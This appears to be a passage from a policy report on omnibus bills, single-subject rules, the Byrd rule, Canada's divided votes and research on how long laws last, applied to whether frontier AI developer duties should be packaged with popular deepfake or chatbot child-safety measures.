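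In trade policy, important decisions have moved away from the floor. The Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 went through one House committee, and the Senate debated it for months and changed it substantially. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 combined scores of bills from 14 House committees and nine Senate committees. The House considered it on the floor for one day, and neither chamber changed it much. It passed the House 376 to 45 and the Senate 85 to 11, so a voter who cared about one part of it would have had trouble knowing which members to blame or thank.

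Party leaders sometimes value this protection from blame. In *The Senate majority party manipulates the way that budgets are brought to the floor*, Hanson (2014) found that packaging spending bills cut recorded votes on amendments to 29 percent of the usual level. Senate majorities packaged bills more often when they were weak and had trouble controlling the floor, partly to spare their members politically damaging votes.

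Negotiators can also use a package to remove provisions that a majority has approved. Late in 2003, Senate Democrats added popular amendments on overtime pay and media ownership to a spending bill. Republicans took them out in the conference committee, and nobody could amend the bill after that. The Democrats filibustered, but they risked blame for a shutdown, and in January 2004 eleven of them switched sides to end the filibuster. Their leader, Tom Daschle, complained that a few people meeting in secret had overruled recorded votes and left "no fingerprints". An AI requirement that wins a floor vote could disappear from a must-pass bill in the same way.

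Krutz replies that the alternative is often no law at all. Rival committees, tight budgets or a hostile president can block separate bills, and packages let Congress act anyway. James Jones, a former chairman of the House Budget Committee, said he wouldn't recommend using big packages regularly but that Congress couldn't have made its budget cuts without one. Krutz also thinks the practice limits itself, since leaders who overuse it risk losing their posts or provoking a veto. On balance, he thinks packages are worth some loss of deliberation.

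His case is strongest for bills like those on public land, which a few senators can block even though hardly anyone else opposes them. It is weaker for bills that are stuck because most members don't want them, since passing more laws is then no benefit in itself. His evidence for self-restraint is also indirect, as he acknowledges. It is mostly the finding that leaders seldom attach prominent bills, but a modest-looking clause can still have large effects.

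Reynolds and Hanson offer a different defence. Committee staff told them that they check additions carefully even when there has been no hearing, because a mistake would embarrass their chair. The staff have reason to describe their own work favourably, but the incentive is plausible. Private checking can catch a badly drafted clause, but voters still don't learn who wanted the clause or what they traded for it.

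A hearing on a frontier AI duty could be useful even if it changed no votes. Developers and outside experts could dispute what an incident report should contain, and their testimony would help the agency that later wrote the rules. A sponsor who plans to attach the duty to a larger package can still hold a hearing on the separate bill first. Staff told Reynolds and Hanson that such formal steps also make a bill a stronger candidate for attachment, because they show leaders that the sponsor has tried the ordinary legislative process.

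## Places that limit packages: single-subject rules and separate votes

People who dislike omnibus bills in Congress often recommend a *single-subject rule* like those in state constitutions, which limit each bill to one subject. According to *The Single-Subject Rule*, 43 state constitutions contain some version of it. Two of those states apply it only to spending bills, and two only to local or special bills. In the other 39, it applies to most ordinary bills.

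Gilbert recounts that Roman lawmakers learned to pass an unpopular measure by joining it to a popular one, and that Rome forbade laws made up of unrelated provisions in 98 BC. In 1844, New Jersey became the first American state to adopt a general single-subject rule. Marshfield (2026) examined the 63 known state convention debates on the rule and found that its drafters were mainly responding to the large number of local and private laws and to statutes that nobody had catalogued. Judges usually say instead that the rule exists to stop logrolls and riders.

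### What counts as one subject

A court can make almost any bill satisfy or violate a single-subject rule by choosing how broadly to define a subject. A deepfake ban and a reporting duty for frontier developers are one subject if the subject is artificial intelligence, and two if the subjects are sexual images and catastrophic risk. Under the most common test, the parts must be *germane*, or reasonably related, to each other or to some general subject. Judges still have to decide how general that subject can be.

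Most courts say they will defer to the legislature, and they have accepted subjects as broad as education, transportation, utilities and public safety. Utah's Supreme Court upheld an education law that merged 14 bills. But Maryland's highest court found the general regulation of corporations too broad to count as one subject, and Pennsylvania's found the same of municipalities. Courts in Ohio and Oklahoma struck down packages of changes to injury lawsuits, while Alaska's highest court upheld a similar package because it accepted "civil actions" as a single subject.

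Challenges under the single-subject rule rarely succeed. A Minnesota court counted only five violations in 148 years. Gilbert's search for cases that raised the rule found 8,787, including 1,010 from 2000 to 2005, though some only mentioned it. He then read the cases from three states and found that challenges succeeded 22 percent of the time in Nevada, 14 percent in South Carolina and 7 percent in Utah. The risk for a typical law is even lower, because most laws are never challenged.

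When a law does fail a single-subject test, some courts strike down all of it and others remove only the offending part. In 1999, the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a whole anti-crime law because it also regulated private welfare providers, and dismissed a gunrunning charge that depended on the law. Legislatures can usually pass the pieces again as separate bills. After Oklahoma's Supreme Court struck down a package of changes to lawsuit rules in 2013, the governor called a special session and the legislature passed 23 of the pieces separately.

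### Judges' politics

A vague rule gives judges room to vote against laws they dislike. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen looked for such voting in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), a study of ballot initiatives, which are laws that citizens propose and voters approve directly. They summarised the study in *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

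They collected 765 votes by appeal judges in 154 cases from five states between 1997 and 2006. They classified each judge by party and each initiative as conservative, liberal or neither, then compared how often judges upheld initiatives that matched their politics with how often they upheld others.

| | Judge's politics match the initiative | Judge's politics don't match |
|---|---|---|
| States with lenient courts (California, Washington) | 88.3% upheld | 80.6% upheld |
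| States with strict courts (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83.2% upheld | 41.1% upheld |

The gap is about 8 percentage points in the lenient states and 42 in the strict ones. It remained after Matsusaka and Hasen controlled for the length of the initiative, the level of the court and how soon the judge faced election. This is strong evidence that politics influences these decisions, but weaker evidence that strict tests cause the problem, since some courts may have adopted a strict test because their judges disliked the initiatives before them.

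*Does Law Matter?* (Gilbert, 2011) found that a ballot proposition's content affects how judges rule on it too. Gilbert used surveys to measure how many subjects each proposition contained. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a single-subject violation in the proposition with the highest count than in the one with the lowest. Their ideology also predicted their votes, especially when the proposition was politically prominent or the law was unclear.

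The two studies are compatible. Most judges are likely to reject a measure that obviously combines unrelated subjects, while rulings on borderline measures depend more on who hears the case. Both studies cover ballot measures, and judges may be more reluctant to overrule a legislature. A judge's party may also be a poor predictor of how they would rule on an AI law, because the parties are less clearly divided over rules for frontier developers than over taxes or immigration.

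### Whether the rules reduce packaging

States with and without a single-subject rule are hard to compare because the seven that Gilbert lists as having no rule are the six New England states and North Carolina. Any difference between the two groups could easily be a difference between New England and the rest of the country.

No study seems to have directly tested whether the rule shortens bills or reduces spending. The closest, Endersby and Towle's *Effects of Constitutional and Political Controls on State Expenditures*, examined several legal limits on state budgets together and found them ineffective or counterproductive. Many of those limits were meant to give governors more control over spending, so the result is weak evidence about single-subject rules. Hasen and Matsusaka wrote in *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) that they knew of no empirical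 study showing that multi-subject initiatives had harmed the public.

Single-subject rules don't stop legislatures from passing packages. Minnesota has such a rule, but its legislature still passes omnibus bills under titles as broad as "An act relating to state government". According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, courts there step in only when a provision has no real connection to the rest of the bill. In Nebraska, opponents of bills on abortion and on medical care for transgender minors filibustered for much of the 2023 session. CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a single-subject rule* (2024) describes how legislators responded by packing many bills into larger ones and putting the abortion and medical care prohibitions into a single bill. The state's Supreme Court upheld that law in 2024. North Dakota's Supreme Court, by contrast, struck down an omnibus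 bill that mostly dealt with state operations and spending.

A single-subject rule could still affect what goes into a package, because legislative lawyers may remove provisions that look risky before anyone votes. It could also strengthen the governor. *Item Veto's Sting* (Brown 2012) models bargaining over a veto and finds that a governor can be far more powerful when the legislature has to send each issue separately. If a frontier duty and a child-safety provision had to be in different bills, a governor who disliked the duty could veto it without also vetoing the child-safety provision.

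The single-subject rule does not prevent trades across separate bills. Gilbert thinks it can make politics less transparent, since voters can see a bargain more easily when both halves are in one bill. He argues that courts should allow logrolls and strike down riders, using his thought experiment about separate votes to tell them apart. Under his approach, courts would strike down a duty on frontier AI developers that passed only because it was attached to a deepfake ban. But courts still mostly ask whether a bill's parts are related.

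### Whether a combined AI law would survive

Of five states that matter for AI legislation, three have a rule that binds ordinary bills.

| State | Does a single-subject rule bind ordinary bills? | How courts have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | No | |
| New York | No, only private and local bills | |
| Utah | Yes, since 1896 | Leniently |
| California | Yes, since 1850 | Leniently in Matsusaka and Hasen's study of ballot initiatives |
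| Illinois | Yes, except for spending bills and code revisions | Usually leniently, but the Supreme Court struck down three laws from 1997 to 1999 |

The text of New York's single-subject rule, in 50 Constitutions' *Private and local bills not to embrace more than one subject*, covers only private and local bills, so it does not apply to a general law on AI. Connecticut's SB 5 also faced no single-subject limit.

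In the other three states, "artificial intelligence" would probably count as one subject. It is narrower than education or public safety, and is similar to the "regulation of gaming", which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted even though the court has rejected several broader subjects. The argument gets weaker as AI spreads. If nearly every business uses AI, a law about AI could start to resemble Maryland's law about corporations.

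A combined law is more open to a single-subject challenge if one of its parts isn't really about AI. A ban on sexual deepfakes may also cover real photographs posted without consent, and legislators may add limits on social media or on phones in schools to a chatbot bill. A sponsor could defend such a bill as a law about online safety, but then the duty on frontier developers would look out of place. Of the 43 states with a single-subject rule, 40 also require the title to express the subject, though Illinois does not. In those 40 states, a title that mentions only children and chatbots may not cover incident reports from frontier developers.

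AI developers are the obvious challengers, but someone charged under the deepfake ban could also attack the whole law because it includes the frontier duty. The defendant in the Illinois gun case benefited in a similar way from the welfare provisions in that law. Adding the duty therefore creates a small legal risk for the ban.

The duty has more to lose than the ban if a court finds that the bill violates the single-subject rule. If the court removes only the offending part, it will probably keep the ban, which is popular and was the subject of most of the debate. If it strikes down the whole bill, the legislature can quickly pass the ban again, but the duty would then need its own majority. A sponsor of a combined bill in Illinois therefore has good reason to leave out anything that doesn't concern AI, even if it would bring a few more votes.

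### The Byrd rule

Congress has no single-subject rule, but the Senate limits what can go into a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority to pass there. Under the *Byrd rule*, named after Senator Robert Byrd, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. The presiding officer decides, normally following the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. Unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, a successful objection removes the provision and the rest of the bill goes forward.

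In 2021, the Senate parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage broke the Byrd rule, and the Senate left it out of that year's pandemic relief act. A requirement that frontier developers publish a safety framework would almost certainly fail too, since it has hardly any effect on the budget, and so would most harm provisions. A condition on federal money has a better chance, which is why supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws tied it to broadband funding.

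The Byrd rule separates provisions by their effect on the budget, so two unrelated spending programs can stay in a bill while two closely related AI rules both have to come out. Forty-one senators who oppose a rider on an ordinary bill can block it by filibustering, but they lose everything else in the bill. Under the Byrd rule, the same 41 can remove the rider and keep the rest, so attaching it to popular provisions doesn't protect it.

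### Separate votes in Canada

In many democracies outside the United States, omnibus bills seem to benefit the executive most, at the legislature's expense. Canada's House of Commons responded in 2017 with Standing Order 69.1, which lets the Speaker divide the vote on a government bill that affects several laws and lacks a common element. The Speaker can do this at second reading, when members vote on the bill in principle, and at third reading, when they vote on the final version.

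Canadian Speakers have required more than a shared theme to keep parts of a bill in a single vote. *The Legislative Process / Form of Bills*, from the House of Commons of Canada, records that in March 2018 the Speaker gave the navigation part of an environmental bill a separate vote but kept together two other parts that referred to each other many times. In June that year, the Deputy Speaker divided a national security bill into three votes, although a member had asked for six.

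According to openparliament.ca (2022), the Speaker gave the AI part of Bill C-27 its own vote in November 2022 because only a privacy theme and one shared definition connected it to the bill's two privacy parts. Members approved the privacy parts 205 to 109 and the AI part 203 to 112 (House of Commons of Canada, *Journals*, 2023). The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, halting all pending bills (Gowling WLG, *Federal privacy reform*).

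Only one member voted for the privacy parts and against the AI part. The other differences came from members who missed one of the two votes. Dividing a question can defeat a contested measure only if some members will vote differently on its parts, and Canadian members vote with their party on most government bills. In an American state legislature with weaker party discipline, the same procedure could easily remove a frontier AI duty.

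The power to divide votes has other limits. It doesn't apply to a budget bill whose provisions the government announced in the budget. Openparliament.ca (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Speaker gave a separate vote to new rules on air travel complaints because they had first appeared in a later economic statement. The Speaker also ruled that the order gave him no power to send those rules to a different committee, so the finance committee would still study them. The Senate has no equivalent power. In June 2025 the House of Commons divided its final vote on a bill about trade and construction projects, but when a senator asked for the same, the Senate's Speaker replied that its rules had no provision for it, according to the Senate of Canada's *One Canadian Economy Bill* (2025).

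Splitting a bill in two still leaves a smaller package in each half. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) shows mathematically that partly dividing a bill doesn't guarantee the results majorities want on each issue.

The Canadian test is much stricter than the one most American courts use. A bill that combined a deepfake ban with a duty on frontier developers would probably satisfy a court in Utah because both parts concern AI, but a Canadian Speaker would probably divide it for the same reason that C-27 was divided. To keep the parts together, a sponsor would have to make them depend on each other. For example, one agency could handle both chatbot complaints and frontier developers' incident reports, using the same definitions, investigators and penalties. These links might also make it harder for a later legislature to repeal one part without rewriting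 the other.

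## How long laws last: studies of amendment and repeal

A duty on frontier AI developers that passes as part of a popular AI bill may not last. Most research on legislatures ends when a bill becomes law, but over the past two decades a few political scientists have followed laws for years to see how soon Congress amends or repeals them. They have identified political conditions that tend to shorten a law's life, but they have learned much less about whether passing a law as a package affects how long it lasts.

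### How researchers measure survival

Most of these studies use *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. The main quantity is the hazard rate, *h*, the chance that a law still intact at the start of a year changes or ends during that year. If *h* is the same every year, the chance that the law is still intact after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

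| Hazard rate per year | Intact after 5 years | Intact after 10 years | Intact after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 8% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

Small differences in the yearly risk of amendment or repeal add up over time. If that risk rises from 5 to 8 percent, a law's chance of lasting ten years falls from 60 to 43 percent.

To find out what raises or lowers the hazard rate, researchers often use a model of this form:

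hazard rate = baseline × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a feature of the law or of the politics around it, and each *b* measures how strongly that feature affects the hazard rate. A feature that multiplies the hazard rate by 1.6 would move a law from the second row of the table to the third.

The method also deals with laws that are still intact when a study ends. A law passed in 2000 and still intact in 2012 lasted at least twelve years, but its full lifespan is unknown. Leaving out such laws would make laws look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis includes the twelve years without requiring an end date.

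Estimates of how long laws last depend heavily on what counts as the end of a law. Congress can repeal a law, rewrite one section of it, move its programs to another agency or strengthen it. A study that counts every amendment as an end will find that laws last a much shorter time than one that counts only repeals.

### Which laws Congress changes

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) studies how long major laws last before Congress amends them. Congress was more likely to amend a law that passed when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a strong, unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from later changes, while a diverse coalition produces a compromise that is easier to change.

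Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed 2,059 federal programs created between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a program in its first ten years had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing form, and a 1 percent chance of ending. Over a decade, the chance of ending or changing form comes to 34 to 40 percent, and the chance of ending to about 10 percent. The risk was higher when control of Congress changed parties. When the party that had been in the majority lost 10 percent of its seats, spending on programs fell by about 4 percent.

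*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) counts 89 major outright repeals from 1877 to 2012, an average of about 1.3 per two-year Congress, based on a search of newspapers and reference works. They include the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal laws in the 1990s.

According to a research summary written for the London School of Economics, the best predictors of repeal are the majority party's unity and its recent return from a long time out of power. The two reinforce each other. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly in the minority, a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity would have raised the chance of repeal by 208 percent, roughly tripling it. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, more unity made no difference. Tax laws and wartime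 laws were also more likely than others to be repealed.

| | Maltzman and Shipan | Berry, Burden and Howell | Ragusa and Birkhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they followed | Major federal laws | 2,059 federal programs, 1971–2003 | Major federal laws, 1877–2012 |
| What counted as the end | Amendment | Termination or a change of form | Repeal |
| Main predictors | Divided government and disagreement between chambers at enactment | A later change in party control, and a program's age | A united majority newly returned to power |

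Congress is more likely to amend a law if the House and Senate disagreed when they enacted it. But Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress is less likely to repeal an existing law while the two chambers are far apart.

*Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) reviews earlier research and reports that the advantage of a strong enacting majority probably lasts only for the first few years. After that, laws passed by a single party become more likely to change than those passed under divided government. By then, the other party may have won an election and be looking for laws to undo.

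The results on party control are somewhat reassuring for AI legislation in states such as California, Illinois and Utah, where one party has controlled the legislature for well over a decade. A new majority that wants to repeal existing laws is unlikely to appear there soon. However, the studies cover Congress, and a duty on frontier developers has opponents in both parties. In those states, a lobbying campaign aimed at the party that passed the duty is a more likely threat to it than a change in party control.

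A chief executive's objections to a law may also be a sign that it will be amended. *Presidential Signing Statements and the Durability of the Law* (2014) covers every law passed from 1977 to 2004. Congress was more likely to amend a law if the president had issued a statement on signing it. Presidents often use these statements to object to parts of a bill that they have decided not to veto. The statement might cause the later amendment, or the same dispute might lead to both. In either case, a governor who accepts a package while publicly criticising its frontier duty gives the duty's opponents criticism they can cite when they try to change it.

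### The first ten years

Repeal is most likely within ten years of a law's passage and much less likely after that, according to Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*. Berry, Burden and Howell found a similar pattern for federal programs. Over long periods, this decline greatly affects how many laws survive. If the annual repeal rate stayed at 5 percent, 36 percent of laws would last twenty years, but if it fell to 2 percent after the tenth year, 49 percent would.

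One explanation is that a law gains supporters as people come to depend on it. Another is that the weakest laws end early, so those that remain are sturdier. Suppose half of a group of laws have a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year and the other half a constant rate of 1 percent. The average rate is 5.5 percent in the first year. After ten years, most of the fragile laws are gone and the average for the survivors is only 3.5 percent, even though no individual law has become safer.

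The difference matters to a sponsor who thinks a frontier duty only has to survive its first few years. If laws gain supporters with age, delaying an attack on the duty helps it survive. If the pattern comes mostly from weak laws being repealed early, an unpopular duty could be as vulnerable in its twelfth year as in its second. Both probably happen, and the studies don't show how much each contributes.

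Being vulnerable to amendment or repeal is a particular problem for AI laws in their early years, when companies and legislators are still learning what the rules cost. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, two years after adopting it. But some early amendments only correct mistakes, and a better-prepared law may need fewer of them. Brenner and Fazekas examined more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the UK passed between 2006 and 2012. Laws were more stable if the government had first assessed their likely effects, especially where elections later shifted power. However, governments may assess their least controversial bills more carefully, so the assessments may not be why the laws lasted.

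### Groups that defend a law

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the best-known account of why some reforms last, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that a reform is safest when it breaks up earlier arrangements and leads people to make investments that depend on the new rules. Good intentions and a large vote at passage protect it much less.

Airline deregulation is his clearest success. After Congress stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, new airlines entered the market, the older ones reorganised their networks, and the fare-setting agency closed. Reversing the reform would have meant rebuilding the agency and undoing years of private investment. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had no such protection. It removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, but no organised group depended on keeping those breaks out of the tax code, and lobbyists soon began winning new ones.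 The farm law of 1996 was supposed to end farmers' reliance on subsidies tied to crop prices. It left the farm lobby intact, and when prices fell, Congress sent farmers emergency money and later restored price-linked subsidies.

Ragusa argues that repeal would be harder than enactment even without such groups. Members writing a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority. In a pure repeal, they can only keep the law or remove it, which leaves little to trade. Ragusa and Birkhead looked at every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills.

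A law's defenders don't always manage to protect it. After the 2024 election, Ragusa predicted that Republicans would find it hard to repeal all of the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 package that included clean-energy tax credits. Many of the subsidised companies were in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their Speaker not to repeal the credits prematurely. In July 2025, Republicans ended or shortened many of the credits anyway, in the same budget law that cut food stamps, but left the package's rules on Medicare drug prices largely in place.

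The form of the benefit may have mattered. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt 2014) compared all the federal tax breaks and spending programs created between 1974 and 2003. Congress was more likely to eliminate the tax breaks, particularly those that benefited only a narrow group. A rule's design, as well as the politics around it, can therefore affect whether it survives.

Some duties on frontier AI developers are likely to create more defenders against repeal than others. A company can publish a safety framework with a small staff and could stop without losing much. A duty to hire outside auditors would create firms whose income depends on it. An office that receives incident reports would have staff, a budget and perhaps a record of useful warnings. Companies that have already paid to comply may want their competitors to bear the same cost, although they might prefer a single weaker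 federal rule. A sponsor who drops audits and keeps only publication to get a bill passed may therefore make the publication duty easier to repeal.

### Laws that last because people stop paying attention

Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* gives evidence against Patashnik's explanation. It summarises a study of more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Survival studies measure how long a law lasts, but they don't show whether something similar would have passed later anyway. To address this, Freitas-Groff compared measures that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. The two groups should be alike except for the result.

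After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually passed did so within the first few decades. After that, the gap between the groups narrowed very slowly.

Freitas-Groff found no sign that adopting a policy increases support for it. He thinks policies last because interest in them fades. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and once interest returns to normal, few people care enough to reverse the result, whether the policy passed or failed. Policies that affected more people or had received more news coverage were less likely to last.

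Both accounts could be right about different policies. Patashnik chose reforms that powerful industries wanted to undo, so those without defenders would probably soon be weakened or repealed. Many state referendums concern matters that no industry cares about, and the resulting laws can last because nobody tries to change them. A duty on frontier AI developers is more like Patashnik's cases, because the companies it covers will keep following it closely after the public has lost interest.

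AI is also receiving more attention each year, so a duty is unlikely to survive just because everyone has forgotten it. Freitas-Groff found signs that policies are less likely to last when there is more room to negotiate over them. Policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Frontier duties are easy to adjust, since a legislature can raise the computing threshold, extend a deadline or cut a penalty without repealing anything.

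His results also suggest that the two halves of an AI package gain different amounts from passing now. In a simulation, the effect of passing a policy with more than 55 percent support was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because such policies were more likely to pass eventually anyway. A deepfake ban left out of this year's package will probably return next year, but a duty left out may not, so passing the package could matter much more for the duty, provided that the duty survives.

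### Whether packaging changes durability

No study seems to have directly tested whether provisions passed in packages last as long as similar ones passed alone. Haselswerdt noted in 2014 that researchers had focused on the political environment and neglected policy design. The closest evidence is about divided government and the length or complexity of laws.

Brenner and Fazekas include length in their model because they expect longer laws to change more often. A longer law contains more detailed provisions, so it leaves officials less freedom to adapt without new legislation. It may also cover more policy areas, any of which a later majority might want to change. Both reasons would apply to many omnibus bills.

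But a package can look fragile even if each of its provisions is unlikely to be amended. Suppose every provision has a 1 percent chance of amendment each year, independently of the others.

| Provisions in the law | Chance that the whole law is intact after 10 years | Chance that any one provision is intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 61% | 90% |
| 10 | 37% | 90% |

Packages would appear short-lived in a study that treats any amendment as the end of a law. A sponsor deciding whether to put a frontier duty in a package needs to know whether doing so changes the hazard rate of the duty itself, so the second column is the wrong one to use.

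Divided government also complicates the comparison. Shaffer (2021) measured the complexity of nearly all federal laws from 1990 to 2014 by mapping the institutions each law relied on, and found that important laws passed under divided government tended to be more complex. Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress amends laws passed under divided government sooner. In a simple comparison, an effect of divided government could therefore look like an effect of complexity, or the reverse.

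Maltzman and Shipan's result is sometimes the best available guide, but it doesn't apply straightforwardly to packages. Their theory suggests that logrolls are less durable because they bring together members who want different things. But a united majority can also pass a package of its own priorities, and laws passed by that kind of coalition were the ones they found most durable. A bill that pairs a popular ban with a contested duty could be either kind of package, depending on who assembled it.

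A better study would follow provisions instead of whole laws. Researchers could use text matching to find bills that passed inside larger ones, pair each with a bill on a similar subject that passed alone, and track both for twenty years. They would need to account for how contested each bill was, because Krutz found that leaders were more likely to attach bills that faced opposition. Those bills would probably have attracted repeal attempts however they had passed.

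### How Congress took the Affordable Care Act apart

Without such a study, there are plausible arguments on both sides. A package can be hard to repeal as a whole, because everyone who values any part of it has a reason to defend it. But opponents can leave the popular parts alone and target the other provisions one at a time.

The Affordable Care Act survived attempts to repeal it but lost individual parts. Republicans voted more than fifty times to repeal some or all of the act, and their repeal campaign failed in 2017 even though they controlled Congress and the presidency. Congress and the courts had already begun removing parts by then, and Congress removed more in the following years.

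| Part of the act | What happened to it | Where Congress made the change |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement that states expand Medicaid | The Supreme Court made it optional in 2012 | |
| Public insurance for long-term care | Congress repealed it in January 2013, before it started | A tax and budget deal |
| Tax penalty for not having insurance | Congress cut it to zero in 2017 | A tax law |
| Board to limit Medicare spending | Congress repealed it in 2018, before it had any members | A budget deal |
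| Tax on expensive health plans | Congress delayed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before it took effect | A spending package |

Scheffler (2024) calls these lost provisions the act's "ghosts" and notes that some of them disappeared with remarkably little attention. He attributes the losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which features that help a bill pass can also make it easier to undo. For example, delaying a tax for several years can make it easier to accept, but it also gives opponents time to repeal the tax before anyone benefits from the revenue.

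In all four cases where Congress acted, it made the change in a larger bill on taxes or spending. This weakens the protection that Ragusa describes. A separate repeal bill leaves little to trade, but a repeal clause in a large package can be part of a new bargain, and members who would have voted against it alone may accept it to get the rest of the package. Opponents of a contested duty can therefore use a package to remove it, even if a package helped it pass.

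A repeal campaign that targets a single provision can still fail. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines three major repeal campaigns, including the one against the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricted labour unions. Unions and their allies tried to repeal the whole act in 1949. When that failed, they concentrated on section 14(b), which lets states ban contracts that require workers to pay union fees. The Democratic Party called for repeal of all or part of the act in nine of its platforms between 1948 and 1980. Section 14(b) survived, and 26 states had used it by 2023.

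Section 14(b) had its own defenders, including businesses in the states that had used it. The long-term care program had no one enrolled, and the Medicare board had no members. Being part of an AI package would probably give a duty on frontier AI developers little protection from repeal unless some people wanted to keep the duty itself. Parents' groups might fight to save a chatbot rule in the same package, but they would have no particular reason to oppose a bill that repealed only incident reporting.

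A delayed start would make this worse. To end developers' opposition, a sponsor might offer them two years to prepare, which is reasonable if they need the time. But during those two years the duty would produce no reports and create no jobs, and its opponents could keep lobbying for another delay.

### The Hyde Amendment

A provision in a temporary bill lapses unless legislators renew it. Congress has renewed the Hyde Amendment every year since 1976, when Henry Hyde, a Republican representative from Illinois, proposed it as a rider to the annual spending bill for health and labour. The amendment bars the use of federal money for most abortions and mainly affects Medicaid, the insurance program for people on low incomes.

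If each renewal had carried a 5 percent chance of failure, the rider would have had about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years. The true risk was probably much lower in most years. But one famous survivor is a poor guide to riders in general, because most of those that lapsed have been forgotten.

The Hyde Amendment, a rider restricting federal funding for abortion, has to be renewed every year. This gives opponents regular chances to remove it, but it also favours whoever already has language in the bill, because negotiators usually start from the previous year's text. Congress has to pass some spending law to keep the government open, and the rider's supporters can refuse to pass one without it. Democrats have held both chambers and the presidency several times since 1976 and renewed the rider each time, though many of them supported it in the earlier decades. In 2021 President Biden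 left it out of his budget, and the House passed a health spending bill without it. The Senate needed Republican votes, and the final law in 2022 included it.

The Hyde Amendment has lasted, but its terms have changed. The first version allowed payment for an abortion only if the woman's life was in danger. In 1977 the House and Senate argued for months over further exceptions, holding up the spending bill, before adding rape and incest. Congress removed those exceptions in 1981 and restored them in 1993. A study that treated any amendment as the end of a law would record the Hyde Amendment as lasting about a year, while one that counted only repeals would record it as still in force.

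The rider's survival fits only part of Patashnik's account. The rider didn't create the movement that defends it, since opponents of abortion were already organised and cared deeply about the issue. And because an agency complies by not spending money, a hostile administration can't easily weaken the rider by neglecting it.

A frontier duty in an annual spending bill would have neither advantage, because officials would need to collect and check reports, and its supporters are fewer and less committed than the anti-abortion movement. Companies would also have less reason to build compliance systems for a rule that might lapse within months. In a project report republished by Grantome, Maltzman and Shipan point out that people who expect a law to change soon may not invest in complying with it. Patashnik thinks such investments help a law survive, so a duty could stay weak because everyone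 expects it to be temporary.

The Hyde Amendment is a more useful model for opponents of the duty, who could use a limitation rider to block its enforcement. Once the rider was in a spending bill, the duty's supporters would have to bargain every year to have it removed.

### The Communications Decency Act and Section 230

In 1995 Congress was rewriting the rules for telephone and cable companies, and members worried about children seeing pornography online. The Senate voted 84 to 16 to add a measure by James Exon, a Democrat from Nebraska, that made it a crime to send minors indecent material over the internet or display it where they could see it. In the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed instead to encourage online services to remove offensive material themselves by protecting them from lawsuits over what their users posted. The House approved their proposal 420 to 4.

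The conference committee put both the indecency provisions and *Section 230*, the protection that Cox and Wyden had written, into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 under the title *Communications Decency Act*. The whole bill passed the House 414 to 16 and the Senate 91 to 5. Civil liberties groups sued at once. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that the indecency provisions violated the right to free speech because they would have suppressed a great deal of lawful speech between adults. It left the rest of the act in force, including Section 230.

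The less prominent provision therefore outlasted the popular one. In an AI package, child-safety rules can be more exposed in court than the frontier duty if they restrict what people or chatbots may say. Frontier duties carry some of the same risk, because a company could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework compels it to speak. If a court strikes down one half of a package, the other half is more likely to survive, as Section 230 did, if the sponsor has included a *severability clause*, which tells courts to keep the remaining provisions when one is invalid.

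Courts affect what a law does after it passes more than repeal studies suggest. *Stepping on Congress* (Maltzman, Mark and colleagues, 2014) found that courts were more likely to interpret major laws passed under divided government or by two chambers that disagreed. The Telecommunications Act passed under divided government, and judges did much to determine what Section 230 meant. Within two years, a federal appeals court had read it as protecting online services even when they knew about harmful posts.

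Congress tried again to protect children with the narrower Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which it passed as part of that year's omnibus spending bill. Courts blocked the law before it took effect, and it never came into force. Putting a provision in a package can help it get through the legislature but doesn't protect it from being blocked in court.

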